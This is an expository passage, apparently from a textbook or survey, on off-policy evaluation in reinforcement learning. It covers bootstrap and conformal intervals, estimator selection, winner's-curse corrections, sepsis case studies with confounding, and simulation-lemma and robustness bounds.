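To bootstrap over episodes, the evaluator runs fitted Q-evaluation on many random resamples of the logged episodes and builds a confidence interval from the spread of the results around the original estimate. *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference*, which introduced the method, warns against resampling individual steps, because steps from the same episode depend on each other. In the paper's test on a small grid, resampling episodes closely reproduced the true distribution of errors, but resampling steps did not.

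*Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference* proves that, with linear functions and completeness, the bootstrap interval's coverage probability approaches the intended level as the log grows. The same resamples can be used to estimate the correlation between two policies' estimates, which helps when comparing both policies from one log. The earlier *Bootstrapping with Models* combined the bootstrap with learned models to get tighter lower bounds from less data, but did not include such a proof.

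*Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates new logs instead of resampling the old one. The method estimates a table of transition probabilities and rewards, runs the behaviour policy in this model to produce many logs of the original size, and applies FQE to each. The spread of the resulting estimates indicates the uncertainty of the original one. The method also works on fragments of episodes. Its guarantee again holds only in the limit of a large log.

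One of their tests used a grid where each move gives a reward of −1 and falling off a cliff gives −50. The table gives the share of nominal 95% intervals that contained the true value, with the average width in brackets. Each share comes from 100 repetitions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

| Logged episodes | Resampled episodes | Resampled steps | Model-based |
|---|---|---|---|
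| 50 | 0.93 (944) | 0.99 (2,370) | 0.72 (687) |
| 100 | 0.99 (67) | 1.00 (264) | 0.86 (96) |
| 200 | 0.94 (5.6) | 0.90 (5.5) | 0.88 (5.6) |
| 500 | 0.93 (3.5) | 0.95 (3.5) | 0.95 (3.5) |

With 50 episodes, the model-based intervals missed the true value more than a quarter of the time, and all three kinds were too wide to be useful. With 500 or more episodes, the methods hardly differed. The model-based method did better on a two-state task. At 100 episodes, its intervals there were about 11% narrower than those from resampled episodes and covered the true value about as often.

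All three methods measure only the variation in the log. If the log contains three handle grips and all succeeded, every resample and every simulated log will show only successful handle grips. The methods also don't correct for a value function of the wrong form. For example, the interval for the regression that ignores how firmly the arm holds the cup would shrink around 0.74 as the log grew.

**Minimax value intervals.** Jiang and Huang (2020), in *Minimax Value Interval for Off-Policy Evaluation and Policy Optimization*, address this kind of bias. The evaluator chooses a family of candidate Q-functions q and a family of candidate occupancy ratios w, and computes

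L(w, q) = q(start) + E_log[w × (r + γq(s′) − q(s, a))],

where q(start) and q(s′) are averages over the target policy's actions. If q is the true Q-function, L equals the policy's value for any w. So if the family contains the true Q-function, the value must lie between the smallest and largest L over all q. The evaluator then searches for the w that makes this range narrowest.

The earlier log, which contains only rim grips, is a one-step example. Choosing w = 1 for cups without handles and 0 for the others gives L = 0.30 + 0.5 × q(handle). If the family allows any success rate for the handle, the interval is 0.30 to 0.80, as before. If it allows only rates between 0.6 and 1, the interval narrows to 0.60 to 0.80, which contains the true value of 0.75. If it allows only rates between 0.6 and 0.8, the interval is 0.60 to 0.70, which excludes the true value.

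If the family of ratios is correct instead, the true w makes L equal to the policy's value for any q. Under certain conditions, both derivations give the same two endpoints, with upper and lower exchanged, so the evaluator does not need to know which family is correct. When one family is correct, the interval's width shows how badly the other fits. If both are wrong, the interval can miss the value.

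This calculation treats the averages over the log as exact. Jiang and Huang show how to add a margin for sampling error, but they describe it as typically too loose to be practical and use the bootstrap in their experiments.

**Conformal prediction** gives an interval for the return of a single episode. In the simplest case, the log comes from the policy being evaluated. The evaluator fits a model that predicts returns, then measures its absolute error on 99 other episodes. Apart from ties, the error on a new episode is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it is at most the 95th smallest of the 99 errors with probability at least 95%. This guarantee holds at any sample size, even with a bad model, though the interval is then wide.

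For a different target policy, importance weights can restore the balance between the logged episodes and the new one. But as Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, point out, the weights multiply along the episode, so the old difficulty with long horizons returns. They propose a method for discounted tasks that never end, where no log contains a complete return:

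1. Fit a model of the whole distribution of returns on one part of the data.
2. For each record in the other part, add up the next k rewards and draw the rest of the return from the model.
3. Draw a subsample that favours records resembling those the target policy would produce.
4. Measure the model's errors on this subsample, and use their 95% point as the half-width of the interval.

With a larger k, the method relies less on the model but needs longer stretches of data. Gan and colleagues prove a lower bound on the coverage probability for large samples, which falls below the stated level when the return model or the estimated weights are inaccurate. In their experiments on artificial data and the mountain-car task, the intervals covered the return more reliably than intervals taken directly from the return model.

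## Choosing an estimator and noticing when it has failed

Estimators that work from logs have settings that the evaluator must choose, such as the threshold for truncating importance weights, or the function family, network size and number of training steps for fitting a value function. These choices can change the estimate. In the cup task, a regression that used the firmness of the grip estimated the policy's value at 0.82, and one that ignored it estimated 0.74. Engineers tuning an image classifier can compare its answers with the labels of held-out images, but a log contains no record of the target policy's value to compare an estimate with. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call this a chicken-and-egg problem in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, because engineers use off-policy evaluation to tune their training algorithms but have nothing to tune the evaluation with.

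### Cross-validating the estimators

For one-step tasks, Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2025), in *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation*, use a noisy substitute for the missing label. With known behaviour probabilities and good data coverage, inverse probability weighting is unbiased, so its estimate on held-out records can serve as a label, and so can the doubly robust estimate. Cief and colleagues call the estimator in this role the validator. The procedure is:

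1. Split the log at random into two parts. Make their sizes proportional to the variances of the candidate estimator and the validator, so that the noisier one gets more data.
2. Apply the candidate to one part and the validator to the other, and square the difference.
3. Repeat this for ten random splits and average the squared differences.
4. Add their standard deviation to the average, which makes it harder for a candidate to win by luck. Choose the candidate with the lowest total.
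5. Apply the chosen estimator to the whole log.

In the earlier example of 1,000 logged attempts to lift a cup, the new policy's true value is 0.75. The candidate estimators are inverse probability weighting, the doubly robust estimator, and a model that predicts that handle grips always succeed, which gives an estimate of 0.80 with hardly any noise. With the doubly robust estimator as validator, the expected squared differences are 0.0026 for the doubly robust estimator, 0.0039 for the model and 0.0097 for inverse probability weighting, which matches the order of their true accuracy. However, the method slightly favours estimators with little noise. Before the penalty in step 4, it would select the model up to a bias of about 0.034, although the model is the more accurate choice only up to about 0.024.

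Cief and colleagues tested cross-validation on nine public classification datasets turned into one-step decision problems. They varied the logging and target policies to get 90 conditions, each with between 107 and 10,000 records. When the task was to choose an estimator and its settings together, cross-validation had about a tenth of the mean squared error of PAS-IF, a method that splits the log into parts that imitate the logging and target policies. For tuning a single estimator, where theory recommended a setting, that setting was usually best, and cross-validation often matched it.

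The validator has to be unbiased, because in the experiments a biased one tended to give better scores to estimators with a similar bias. Using more splits doesn't correct for a log that is unrepresentative by chance. If the 50 recorded handle grips happened to go unusually well, every split draws on those same grips, and the validator's estimates are too high on average. An unbiased validator is usually too noisy to use for long episodes, and Cief and colleagues leave the extension to reinforcement learning as future work.

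### Testing value functions against each other

When episodes have many steps, an evaluator can instead check which candidate value function fits the Bellman equation, whose two sides are Q(s, a) and r + γQ(s′). Choosing the function with the smallest average squared difference between the two sides over all records can reject the correct function when the environment is random.

Suppose state A leads to B or C with equal probability, B then gives a reward of 1, and C gives 0. The correct values are 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. A wrong candidate assigns 0.65, 0.9 and 0.4. If half the records come from A and a quarter each from B and C, the average squared difference between a state's value and the reward plus the next state's value is 0.125 for the correct function and 0.074 for the wrong one. The correct function does worse because the value of the state after A varies, and squaring counts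 that variation as error. To subtract it, the evaluator would need two independent next states for the same record, but a log contains only one.

Liu and colleagues avoid squaring. Their method, LSTD-Tournament, builds on LSTDQ and scores each candidate Qᵢ by

the largest value, over all candidates Q_k, of | average of Q_k(s, a) × [Qᵢ(s, a) − r − γQᵢ(s′)] |.

Differences caused by chance in the next state now cancel in the average, and multiplying by Q_k reveals errors that would otherwise cancel between states. In the example, the correct function scores 0 and the wrong one scores 0.025, so the method chooses correctly.

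Liu and colleagues prove that if one of m candidates is exactly right, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error of the chosen value estimate is at most

(24 V_max³ / σ) × √(ln(8m/δ) / n),

where n is the number of logged transitions, V_max the largest possible return and σ a measure of data coverage. Halving the error takes four times as much data. For BVFT, an earlier method of the same kind, the guarantee needs sixteen times as much. The bound is loose in absolute terms. With 15 candidates, 3,200 transitions, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it is about 12 for a value that cannot exceed 1.

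Liu and colleagues also propose a way to test methods for selecting among candidate value functions. Previous studies trained the candidates by fitted Q-evaluation, which was unstable and gave little control over how wrong each one was. They instead start from a simulated one-legged hopping robot and make 15 copies of it with different gravity, from about Earth's to five times as strong, and 15 more with different amounts of noise. One copy stands in for the real environment and supplies the log. Each copy in the candidate set supplies a value function, computed by running the target policy 128 times from each logged situation. The selection method then picks a copy, and the method's error is the difference between the policy's value in that copy and in the "real" one.

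LSTD-Tournament was the most reliable method across these tests. Others sometimes did better but failed badly when the "real" environment changed. For example, picking the simulator with the smallest error in predicting the next state worked poorly when the environment was very noisy. LSTD-Tournament also generally beat three methods with access to the simulators themselves, which the researchers had expected to do better. The choice was hardest when the candidates differed moderately, because any choice was accurate when they were nearly identical and the right one was easy to spot when they were very different. When none of the candidates was correct, every method's error grew as the candidates got further from the truth.

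### Which estimator wins under which conditions

An evaluator may prefer to choose an estimator in advance, from published comparisons. Voloshin and colleagues built COBS, an early benchmark for this purpose, and published their study in 2021. Cief and colleagues cite the study for the finding that an estimator's accuracy can vary greatly between target policies, so no estimator is best everywhere.

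Rawat compared seven estimators on a simulated task in which a social worker decides at each step whether a family gets an extra home visit. The family's situation has five levels, and a visit makes an improvement more likely but has a cost. Rawat knows the target policy's true value exactly, and it is about 5.7 for 16 steps. The table gives each estimator's root mean squared error over 500 simulated logs.

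| Estimator | Error with 2,000 episodes of 16 steps | Error as a share of the true value, 500 episodes of 64 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted model of the dynamics and rewards | 0.11 | 3% |
| State weights | 0.21 | 13% |
| Self-normalised doubly robust | 0.34 | 21% |
| Doubly robust | 0.37 | 124% |
| Self-normalised per-decision importance sampling | 0.46 | 29% |
| Per-decision importance sampling | 0.60 | 206% |
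| Ordinary importance sampling | 1.56 | 285% |

The fitted model had the lowest error at both lengths, but the task suits it. With five states and two actions, a table can represent the dynamics exactly, and every part of the table gets plenty of data. Self-normalising barely changed the doubly robust estimator's error at 16 steps but cut it by a factor of six at 64. The 64-step figure for ordinary importance sampling greatly understates its error. Rawat calculates that the episode weight has a variance of 5.8 billion at that length, and the episodes responsible for it are so rare that none appear in the 500 simulated logs.

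Rawat then gave the estimators wrong inputs, with 500 episodes of 16 steps. A wrong value model made the model-based estimate too high by 0.38 on average, for a total error of 0.41. The doubly robust estimate with the same wrong model was nearly unbiased, but its error was 0.78, so the model-based estimate was still more accurate. With more data, the bias of 0.38 stays, while the doubly robust error falls to about 0.37 at 2,000 episodes, which is roughly where the doubly robust estimate becomes more accurate.

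Wrong behaviour probabilities caused much larger errors. With them, per-decision importance sampling had an error of 87 on a true value of 5.7. The doubly robust estimator had a correct value model, so its average over many logs was close to the true value, but its typical error on a single log, which is all an evaluator has, was still 6.4.

The doubly robust estimator is therefore a good default for short episodes with recorded probabilities. With 1,000 episodes of 8 steps, Rawat found that its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 94.5% of the time. For long episodes, the evaluator generally needs a fitted model or state weights, and must assume that the recorded state is complete. If nobody recorded the behaviour probabilities, a fitted value function is safer than long products of estimated ratios.

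Published error figures can also mislead, because they may leave out the logs for which self-normalised importance sampling is undefined. In another of Rawat's examples, with ten steps, the estimate was undefined for 21 of 40 small logs, so an average over the remaining 19 makes the method look better than it is.

### Choosing a policy from little data

An engineer with a small log often has to use it both to choose a training algorithm and to score the resulting policy. If only a few episodes in the log succeeded, a single random split into training and scoring parts can mislead. The successes may all fall in the scoring part, where no algorithm can learn from them, or all in the training part, leaving none in the scoring part to show that a policy is good.

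Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, in *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data*, call their remedy split-select-retrain:

1. Split the episodes at random into two halves.
2. Train every combination of algorithm and settings on one half, and score the resulting policies on the other half by off-policy evaluation.
3. Repeat with new random splits, five times in the main experiments, and average each combination's scores.
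4. Take the combination with the highest average and train it again on all the data.

In a simulated sepsis task with 1,000 patients and 540 combinations, the policies chosen in this way, with five random splits, earned an average of 6.75 when run in the simulator, compared with 7.86 for the best available policy. With two random splits, the average was 2.40. Ordinary cross-validation gave 0.74 with two folds and −1.92 with five. Five folds leave only 200 patients to score each policy on, which is very few for importance sampling, while two folds give only two repetitions. The advantage of repeated splits was smaller with 5,000 patients.

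Nie and colleagues point out that the procedure does not accurately estimate the final policy's value, because the final training uses all the data. The averages from step 3 are for policies trained on half the data, and the selected average is the highest of 540. An engineer who also needs a reliable estimate has to set aside some episodes before step 1.

### The winner's curse in held-out scores

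If an engineer scores many policies on the same held-out data and reports the best score, the winner's curse again biases that score upward. Suppose 50 policies all have a true value of 0.60, and each held-out score has an independent standard error of 0.05. The best score is 0.71 on average, which gives an ordinary 95% interval of about 0.61 to 0.81. Across such experiments, the interval around the best score misses the true value 72% of the time.

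The simplest correction, as with real trials, is to divide the 5% risk of error by the number of policies. For 50 policies, the interval grows from 1.96 to 3.29 standard errors on either side. The winner's interval is then about 0.55 to 0.88, which includes 0.60. The correction is valid even if the scores are correlated, and the interval widens slowly as policies are added, reaching 3.9 standard errors for 540. These multipliers assume roughly normal errors, and heavy importance weights can make that assumption badly wrong in the tails.

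The corrected interval is valid, but the score of 0.71 is still too high because the same data were used to pick the winner and to score it. Picking the winner on half of the held-out data and scoring it on the other half removes this bias but widens the interval to ±0.14.

Counting the policies is harder when each result influences the next attempt. Suppose an engineer tests one policy a day for ten days and learns only whether it beat the previous best. Each day's policy depends on the earlier results, so there is one possible policy on the first day, two on the second, four on the third, and 1,023 over all ten days. The correction has to cover all of them, which takes a margin of about 4.1 standard errors instead of the 2.8 for ten policies fixed in advance. If the engineer sees the exact scores, there are far more possible policies, and only fresh data gives a simple guarantee.

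### Signs that an estimate has failed

The evaluator can check for most failures without knowing the policy's true value. It helps to run these checks before looking at the preferred policy's score, when there is less temptation to explain failures away.

| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The effective sample size is a handful of episodes, or one episode has much of the weight | The two policies differ too much over a whole episode |
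| The average importance weight is far from 1 | Actions missing from the log, or wrong behaviour probabilities |
| The estimate is outside the possible range of returns | A few very large weights |
| Two estimators differ by more than their intervals allow | Noisy weights, a wrong value model, or both |
| The behaviour policy's estimated value misses the average recorded return | A wrong value model |
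| A random or no-treatment policy scores well | Missing actions, or reasons for the logged actions that nobody recorded |
| The score moves a lot with the weight cap, the random seed or the split | The answer depends on settings that the evaluator picked arbitrarily |

Testing the estimator on the behaviour policy takes almost no extra work, and it is the one case where the evaluator knows roughly what the answer should be. Agreement between a doubly robust estimate and the estimate it is meant to confirm is weaker evidence than it seems, because both usually use the same fitted value function.

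### Sepsis: when doing nothing looks best

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors in intensive care give fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and adjust both every few hours. Hospitals keep detailed records of these decisions, and testing an unproven policy on patients would be dangerous, so sepsis has become a common test case for off-policy evaluation.

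Doctors treat the sickest patients most, so the untreated patients are healthier to begin with. If the records show how sick each patient was, the evaluator can in principle correct for this. Suppose one patient in five is severely ill, and doctors treat all of the severe cases and half of the mild ones. Without treatment, 95% of the mild cases and 20% of the severe cases would survive, so a policy of never treating anyone has a true survival rate of 0.80. But the only untreated patients in the log are mild cases. Self-normalised importance sampling averages over them as if they represented all patients and returns 0.95. The evaluator can detect the problem because the average weight is 0.8 instead of 1.

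Unrecorded reasons for treatment are harder to detect. Suppose 1,000 patients have identical charts, but doctors at the bedside can see that half are much sicker. They give a vasopressor to 80% of the sicker patients and 20% of the others. The drug raises survival from 50% to 60% in the sicker group and leaves it at 95% in the other.

| | True survival rate | Estimate from the log |
|---|---|---|
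| Treat nobody | 0.725 | 0.86 |
| Treat everybody | 0.775 | 0.67 |
| The doctors' own practice | 0.765 | 0.765 |

The estimate reverses the true ranking of the policies. According to the charts, every patient had a one-in-two chance of treatment, so each untreated patient has a weight of 2, the average weight is 1 and the effective sample size is 500. A fitted value function gives the same numbers, and more patients would only narrow the interval around 0.86. This is unobserved confounding, in which something missing from the records affects both the action and the outcome. The only warning sign from the table above that appears here is a no-treatment policy that scores well.

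A sensitivity analysis shows how strong the hidden reasons would have to be to overturn a result. Suppose they can multiply or divide the odds of treatment by at most Γ. Of the 500 untreated patients, 430 survived. The lowest survival rate for treating nobody that is consistent with the log is then

430 / (430 + 70Γ).

In the example, the doctors' bedside impression changes the odds by a factor of 4, and the estimate of 0.86 becomes a range from 0.61 to 0.96. The lower end of that range falls below the doctors' 0.765 once Γ reaches about 1.9.

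More information about the hidden factor can narrow the range. Rawat simulated a retailer that offers promotions more often when its customers are in the mood to buy, which its records do not show. The ordinary estimate's error grew steadily as the link between mood and promotions strengthened. Adjusting for recorded market conditions removed the error because those conditions accounted for the link between mood and sales. Rawat also describes work by Bennett and Kallus on a sepsis simulator, where the physician knows whether a patient has diabetes but the analyst's data show this only in part. Their method uses earlier and current clinical measurements as stand-ins for the missing fact. It ranked policies correctly in 82% to 100% of the cases in which ordinary estimators failed. Such methods need measurements that are related to the hidden factor in specific ways, and analysts cannot confirm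 those relationships from the log alone.

#### A high score that rests on two patients

A careful held-out test can still provide very little evidence about how a policy will perform. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, trained a language model to imitate clinicians' choices among 25 combinations of vasopressor and fluid doses. Every four hours, the system draws eight proposals from the model, and a separate value function picks one. The return is +1 if the patient survives and −1 if not, slightly discounted for time, so every value must lie between −1 and 1.

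On 500 held-out patients, the doubly robust estimate was 0.881 for the new policy and 0.667 for the clinicians, a difference of 0.214 (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300). About 15% of these patients died. If length of stay did not change, a value of 0.881 would mean that fewer than 5% would have died under the new policy, which is hard to believe. Pei and colleagues warn against reading their values as changes in mortality.

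The paper's diagnostics show that the records provide little evidence about this policy. The effective sample size was 1.9 of 500, and one patient had two thirds of the weight. Pei and colleagues limited each decision's importance ratio to between 1/20 and 20, and the limits affected 47% of the decisions. Because the ratios average 1, at most 5% of them should exceed 20. So in at least four decisions out of ten, the new policy was less than a twentieth as likely as the clinicians to choose the treatment the patient received.

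Several other signs from the checklist appear in the same results. A policy that picks doses at random got an impossible doubly robust estimate of −1.498 and a fitted Q-evaluation estimate of 0.395. Another policy, which uses the value function directly, got an impossible 1.136, so choosing the policy with the highest estimate would have meant relying on an error. For the clinicians' own policy, all the weights are 1, so the doubly robust estimate of 0.667 is close to the average recorded return, which nearly gives the policy's true value. Fitted Q-evaluation gave 0.567, with an interval of 0.553 to 0.581. Its error of about 0.10 is nearly as large as the 0.118 advantage it found for the new policy. The narrow intervals leave out this kind of error because the researchers kept the fitted models fixed when they resampled the patients.

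Even a small neural network trained only to copy the clinicians had an effective sample size of just 2.5. The patients had about ten decisions each, and an average squared ratio of 1.7 per decision is enough to produce that figure. Pei and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues that had an effective sample size of 3.3 from 2,531 intensive-care admissions.

For a second hospital, with 571 patients, they mixed each policy with the clinicians' behaviour so that it could be evaluated from the records. They chose the proportions so that the effective sample size was at least a tenth of the number of validation patients at every step and no patient had more than a tenth of the weight. The new policy's advantage was then 0.058, with an interval of −0.043 to 0.172. The random policy scored 0.330, the same as the clinicians. After mixing, it was partly the clinicians' own policy,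 so the test had little power to tell good policies from bad ones.

#### Scoring a plan in a simulated patient

Some researchers evaluate sepsis policies on simulated patients, which avoids importance weights. In *EHR-MPC*, Pickard, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a network, which they call a digital twin, on records from eight hospitals to predict what happens next to a patient. At each decision, their system simulates several treatment sequences in the twin, picks the one with the best predicted outcome, carries out the first step and plans again with the patient's new measurements.

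Pickard and colleagues report that the system did better than reinforcement-learning policies in simulation but about as well under importance sampling, which uses the recorded outcomes of real patients. If the twin that planned the treatments also supplies the simulated score, the winner's curse alone could produce this pattern, because it would inflate the system's score but not that of a policy that learned from the records without the twin. The twin also learned from treatments that doctors chose partly for unrecorded reasons, so it may predict that untreated patients do well.

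## Bounding the error of a simulator and of a changed environment

Testing a policy on a simulated patient or robot avoids importance weights, but the accuracy of the score depends on the accuracy of the simulator. If an evaluator can bound the simulator's error at each step, a classical result called the simulation lemma gives a bound on the error of the score. Similar bounds apply when the deployment environment differs from the test conditions by a limited amount. These bounds cover the worst case, so they are often loose.

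### The simulation lemma

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If a real cup slips 25% of the time and a simulated one 10%, the distance is 0.15. Let e be the largest distance between the real and simulated distributions of the next state, over all states and actions. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and the two environments have the same rewards and starting situations.

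Imagine a hybrid environment that follows the real dynamics for the first k steps and the simulator's dynamics afterwards. With k = 0 it is the simulator, and with k = H it is the deployment environment. Raising k by one changes the dynamics of a single step. Episodes reach that step with the same probabilities as before, and the expected return after each possible next state is a number between 0 and 1. The average of such a number changes by at most e when the distribution of the next state changes by e. Going from k = 0 to k = H takes H such changes, so

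| J(π, M̂) − J(π, M*) | ≤ H × e.

If the error differs between steps, the bound is the sum of the per-step errors. In the slippery-cup example, the simulated and real success rates differed by 0.15 for grasping and 0.10 for placing, so the gap can be at most 0.25 by the lemma. The actual gap was 0.21.

The bound is looser over more than two steps. With H = 50 and e = 0.01, it is 0.5, so a simulated score of 0.81 guarantees only that the real value is at least 0.31. With 100 steps and the same e, the bound is 1, and any simulator's error is within that.

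Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that adding up the errors counts some of them twice. They track the overlap between the real and simulated distributions, meaning the probability the two have in common. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − e of the overlap, so at least (1 − e)^H remains after H steps. For returns between 0 and 1, the gap is therefore at most 1 − (1 − e)^H, which is 0.395 instead of 0.5 in the example.

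No general bound can be smaller. If the simulated robot never drops the cup, while the real one drops it with probability 0.01 at each step and then fails, the simulated value over 50 steps is 1 and the real value is 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.605. The worst case requires errors that all change the value in the same direction and cannot be undone. If the robot could pick the cup up at the next step, and the return were the share of steps it spent holding the cup, the same error would lower the value by only about 0.01.

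### The discounted form and a test of its size

For tasks without a fixed end and with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the usual form of the lemma is

| J(π, M̂) − J(π, M*) | ≤ γe / (1 − γ)².

If the rewards are also wrong by up to ε, the bound grows by ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the bound is 99 on a value that cannot exceed 100. Lobel and Parr's version is

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e)),

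which gives about 50. Their worst case resembles the earlier machine that earns 1 per step until it breaks down. One environment contains a machine that never breaks, and in the other it breaks with probability e per step.

Rawat compared the bound with the actual error on an engine-replacement task. The engine has low or high mileage, and the owner keeps or replaces it. Only one of the four transitions is random. A low-mileage engine that the owner keeps has a one-in-two chance of reaching high mileage. For each sample size, Rawat estimated the transition probabilities 200 times and solved the fitted model each time. The bound uses a form of the lemma with twice the constant given above. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 90 times the sum of the absolute errors in the transition probabilities.

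| Samples per state and action | Average error in the probabilities | Average error in the value | Average bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.156 | 0.50 | 14.0 |
| 100 | 0.076 | 0.24 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.026 | 0.083 | 2.3 |
| 5,000 | 0.011 | 0.036 | 1.0 |

The bound held in all 1,600 fitted models. It was about 28 times the actual error at every sample size, and both shrank at about the usual statistical rate. With 25 samples, the bound was larger than 10, the highest possible value. The fitted models still led to the correct policy every time, so a loose bound does not mean the simulator is useless.

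### Estimating the simulator's error

Rawat could calculate the bound because the true probabilities were known. An evaluator has to estimate the simulator's error from real data, which adds a margin for sampling error. When an action has two possible outcomes, the distance between the observed and the true distribution is the error in one probability, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. In the engine task, with 5,000 samples for each of the four state–action pairs, all four distances are below 0.023 with 95% confidence. The resulting bound is about 4.1, which is four times the bound from the true error and more than 100 times the actual error in the value.

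For a fitted table with 100 state–action pairs and two outcomes each, guaranteeing e ≤ 0.01 takes about 41,000 samples per pair, or 4.1 million in all. That is 83,000 episodes of 50 steps, even if they visit all the pairs equally often. The resulting bound on the gap is 0.395, and twelve real trials of the policy give a Hoeffding interval of about the same width. But the bound from the 83,000 episodes holds for every policy at once, while the twelve trials cover only one policy that the evaluator fixed beforehand.

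The evaluator can only measure a neural-network simulator's average error over some set of real transitions, because the simulator has no table to check entry by entry. Those transitions may differ from the ones the policy encounters.

### Why the bound must hold for every candidate

If the evaluator fixed the policy without using the simulator, only the simulator's errors along that policy's path matter. Measuring those errors requires running the policy in the real environment, where its returns estimate its value directly. If an algorithm chose the policy in the simulator, the winner's curse probably makes the errors along its path larger than average, so the evaluator needs a bound that holds for every policy the algorithm could have chosen.

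Dann and colleagues, whose method trains a simulator against the policy that would exploit it, require the data to cover what every candidate policy does in the real environment. Each state–action pair's share of a policy's real visits must be at most κ times its share of the data. The average error along any candidate's path is then at most κ times the average error on the data, so over H steps the gap between simulated and real return is at most H × κ × (average error on the data). Suppose the simulator's average error on real transitions is 0.001 and episodes last 50 steps. The bound is 0.05 if κ = 1, 0.5 if κ = 10 and 1 if κ = 20, which is useless when returns lie between 0 and 1.

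Their finite-sample guarantee multiplies κ by the sum of several errors:

- the smallest error that any simulator in the chosen family can achieve,
- twice the largest difference between the error measured on the sample and the true average error,
- the amount by which training fell short of the best fit,
- the errors that the critic, the network that compares real and simulated transitions, cannot detect.

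More data of the same kind reduces only the sampling error, not κ. If a candidate policy can reach a state that the data never cover, κ is infinite and there is no guarantee. The evaluator usually cannot measure κ, because it depends on which states every candidate policy would visit in the real environment.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes another version of the lemma, which replaces the coverage constant with a penalty for the difference between the evaluated policy and the one that collected the data. This penalty can be large too. Rawat quotes a bound by Janner and colleagues for simulated stretches of k steps that start from logged states. With γ = 0.99, k = 5 and a model error of 0.01, the bound's total penalty is 10 on a value of up to 100 if the two policies are identical. A difference of 0.01 between them at each step adds more than 188.

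If every policy's simulated and real values differ by at most B, then training in the simulator and choosing the policy with the highest simulated value gives a policy at most 2B worse in reality than the best one. The chosen policy's real value is at least its simulated value minus B. Its simulated value is at least as high as that of the policy that is best in reality, and the best policy's simulated value is at least its real value minus B.

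### Small errors in continuous states

Total variation is a poor measure of simulator error when states are continuous, such as positions or speeds. If the simulator always puts the cup 0.1 mm to the left of where it really lands, the simulated and real distributions have no point in common. Their total variation distance is then 1, the largest possible, although the error may not matter.

For such tasks, Dann and colleagues recommend the Wasserstein distance, the minimum average distance that the outcomes of one distribution must move to match the other. In the example it is 0.1 mm. The bound multiplies this distance by L, the largest change in expected return per millimetre. If moving the cup by 1 mm changes the success rate by at most 2 percentage points, each step contributes at most 0.002, and 50 steps at most 0.10.

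The value of L is hard to justify for tasks that involve contact. A gripper that is 1 mm too far to the left may miss the handle, so the success rate can drop from 90% to 0 over a tiny distance. L is then so large that the bound is useless again.

### Guarantees from many simulators

Domain randomisation trains a policy in many simulators with different settings. If one of them matches the deployment environment exactly, the policy's real value is at least its lowest value across the simulators. The average across the simulators gives a weaker guarantee. A policy that averages 0.95 over ten simulators could score 1 in nine of them and 0.5 in the one that matches reality. With the same average over 20 simulators, the real value could be 0.

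In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and Jin (2021) model the simulator as a set of environments with adjustable parameters, such as friction. They prove that, under mild conditions, a policy trained in the simulator without any real data does nearly as well in the real world as the best policy for it. Memory is important to this result because it lets the agent work out the friction from how objects have moved so far. They measure how far the trained policy falls short of the best real-world policy, so a small gap does not mean that the simulated score is accurate.

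According to *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025), the bound from this line of work grows in proportion to N³ log N when all N candidate simulators are equally likely, so going from 10 to 100 candidates multiplies it by 2,000. The paper studies an alternative in which the engineer uses logged real data to find plausible settings, then randomises mainly over those.

Neither approach helps if no setting matches reality. Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) study this case in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*. They prove that when the simulator's error is e, a policy trained in it can be worse than the best policy for the real environment by an amount proportional to e, and that correcting this by adding random actions may take a number of real episodes exponential in H. They instead train a varied set of exploring policies in the simulator, run them in the real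 environment and learn the final policy from the data they collect. On a real robot arm that had to push a puck, standard transfer succeeded in none of six trials and the new method succeeded in all six. The exact 95% intervals for the two success rates, 0 to 0.46 and 0.54 to 1, do not overlap.

### The worst case over nearby conditions

Real trials avoid the simulator's errors, but conditions may change after the test. If the evaluator can put an upper bound on the size of the change, they can report the policy's lowest value under any change within that bound.

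Let P be the distribution of episodes in the test and Q the unknown distribution in deployment. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another name for relative entropy, measures how far Q is from P:

KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(τ) × ln[Q(τ) / P(τ)], summed over all episodes τ.

It is 0 if the two are the same. The worst-case value at radius ρ is the lowest average return under any Q with KL(Q ‖ P) ≤ ρ. This set of distributions is called a KL ball. Searching through it directly would be hard, but the answer equals

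max over λ > 0 of { −λ ln E_P[e^(−G/λ)] − λρ },

where G is the return of an episode. This dual formula requires only the returns observed in the test and a search over one number, λ. A smaller λ gives bad episodes more weight in the average. For a known P, every λ gives a valid lower bound, so a rough search makes the result more cautious but not wrong.

Suppose a robot's tested success rate is 0.80 and the radius is 0.05. The λ that gives the highest lower bound is about 1.43. The average of e^(−G/λ) is then 0.8 × 0.497 + 0.2 = 0.598, and the formula gives 1.43 × 0.515 − 1.43 × 0.05 = 0.665. In the worst case, the failure rate rises from 20% to 33.5%.

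| Radius | Guaranteed success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 0.665 |
| 0.10 | 0.605 |
| 0.20 | 0.52 |

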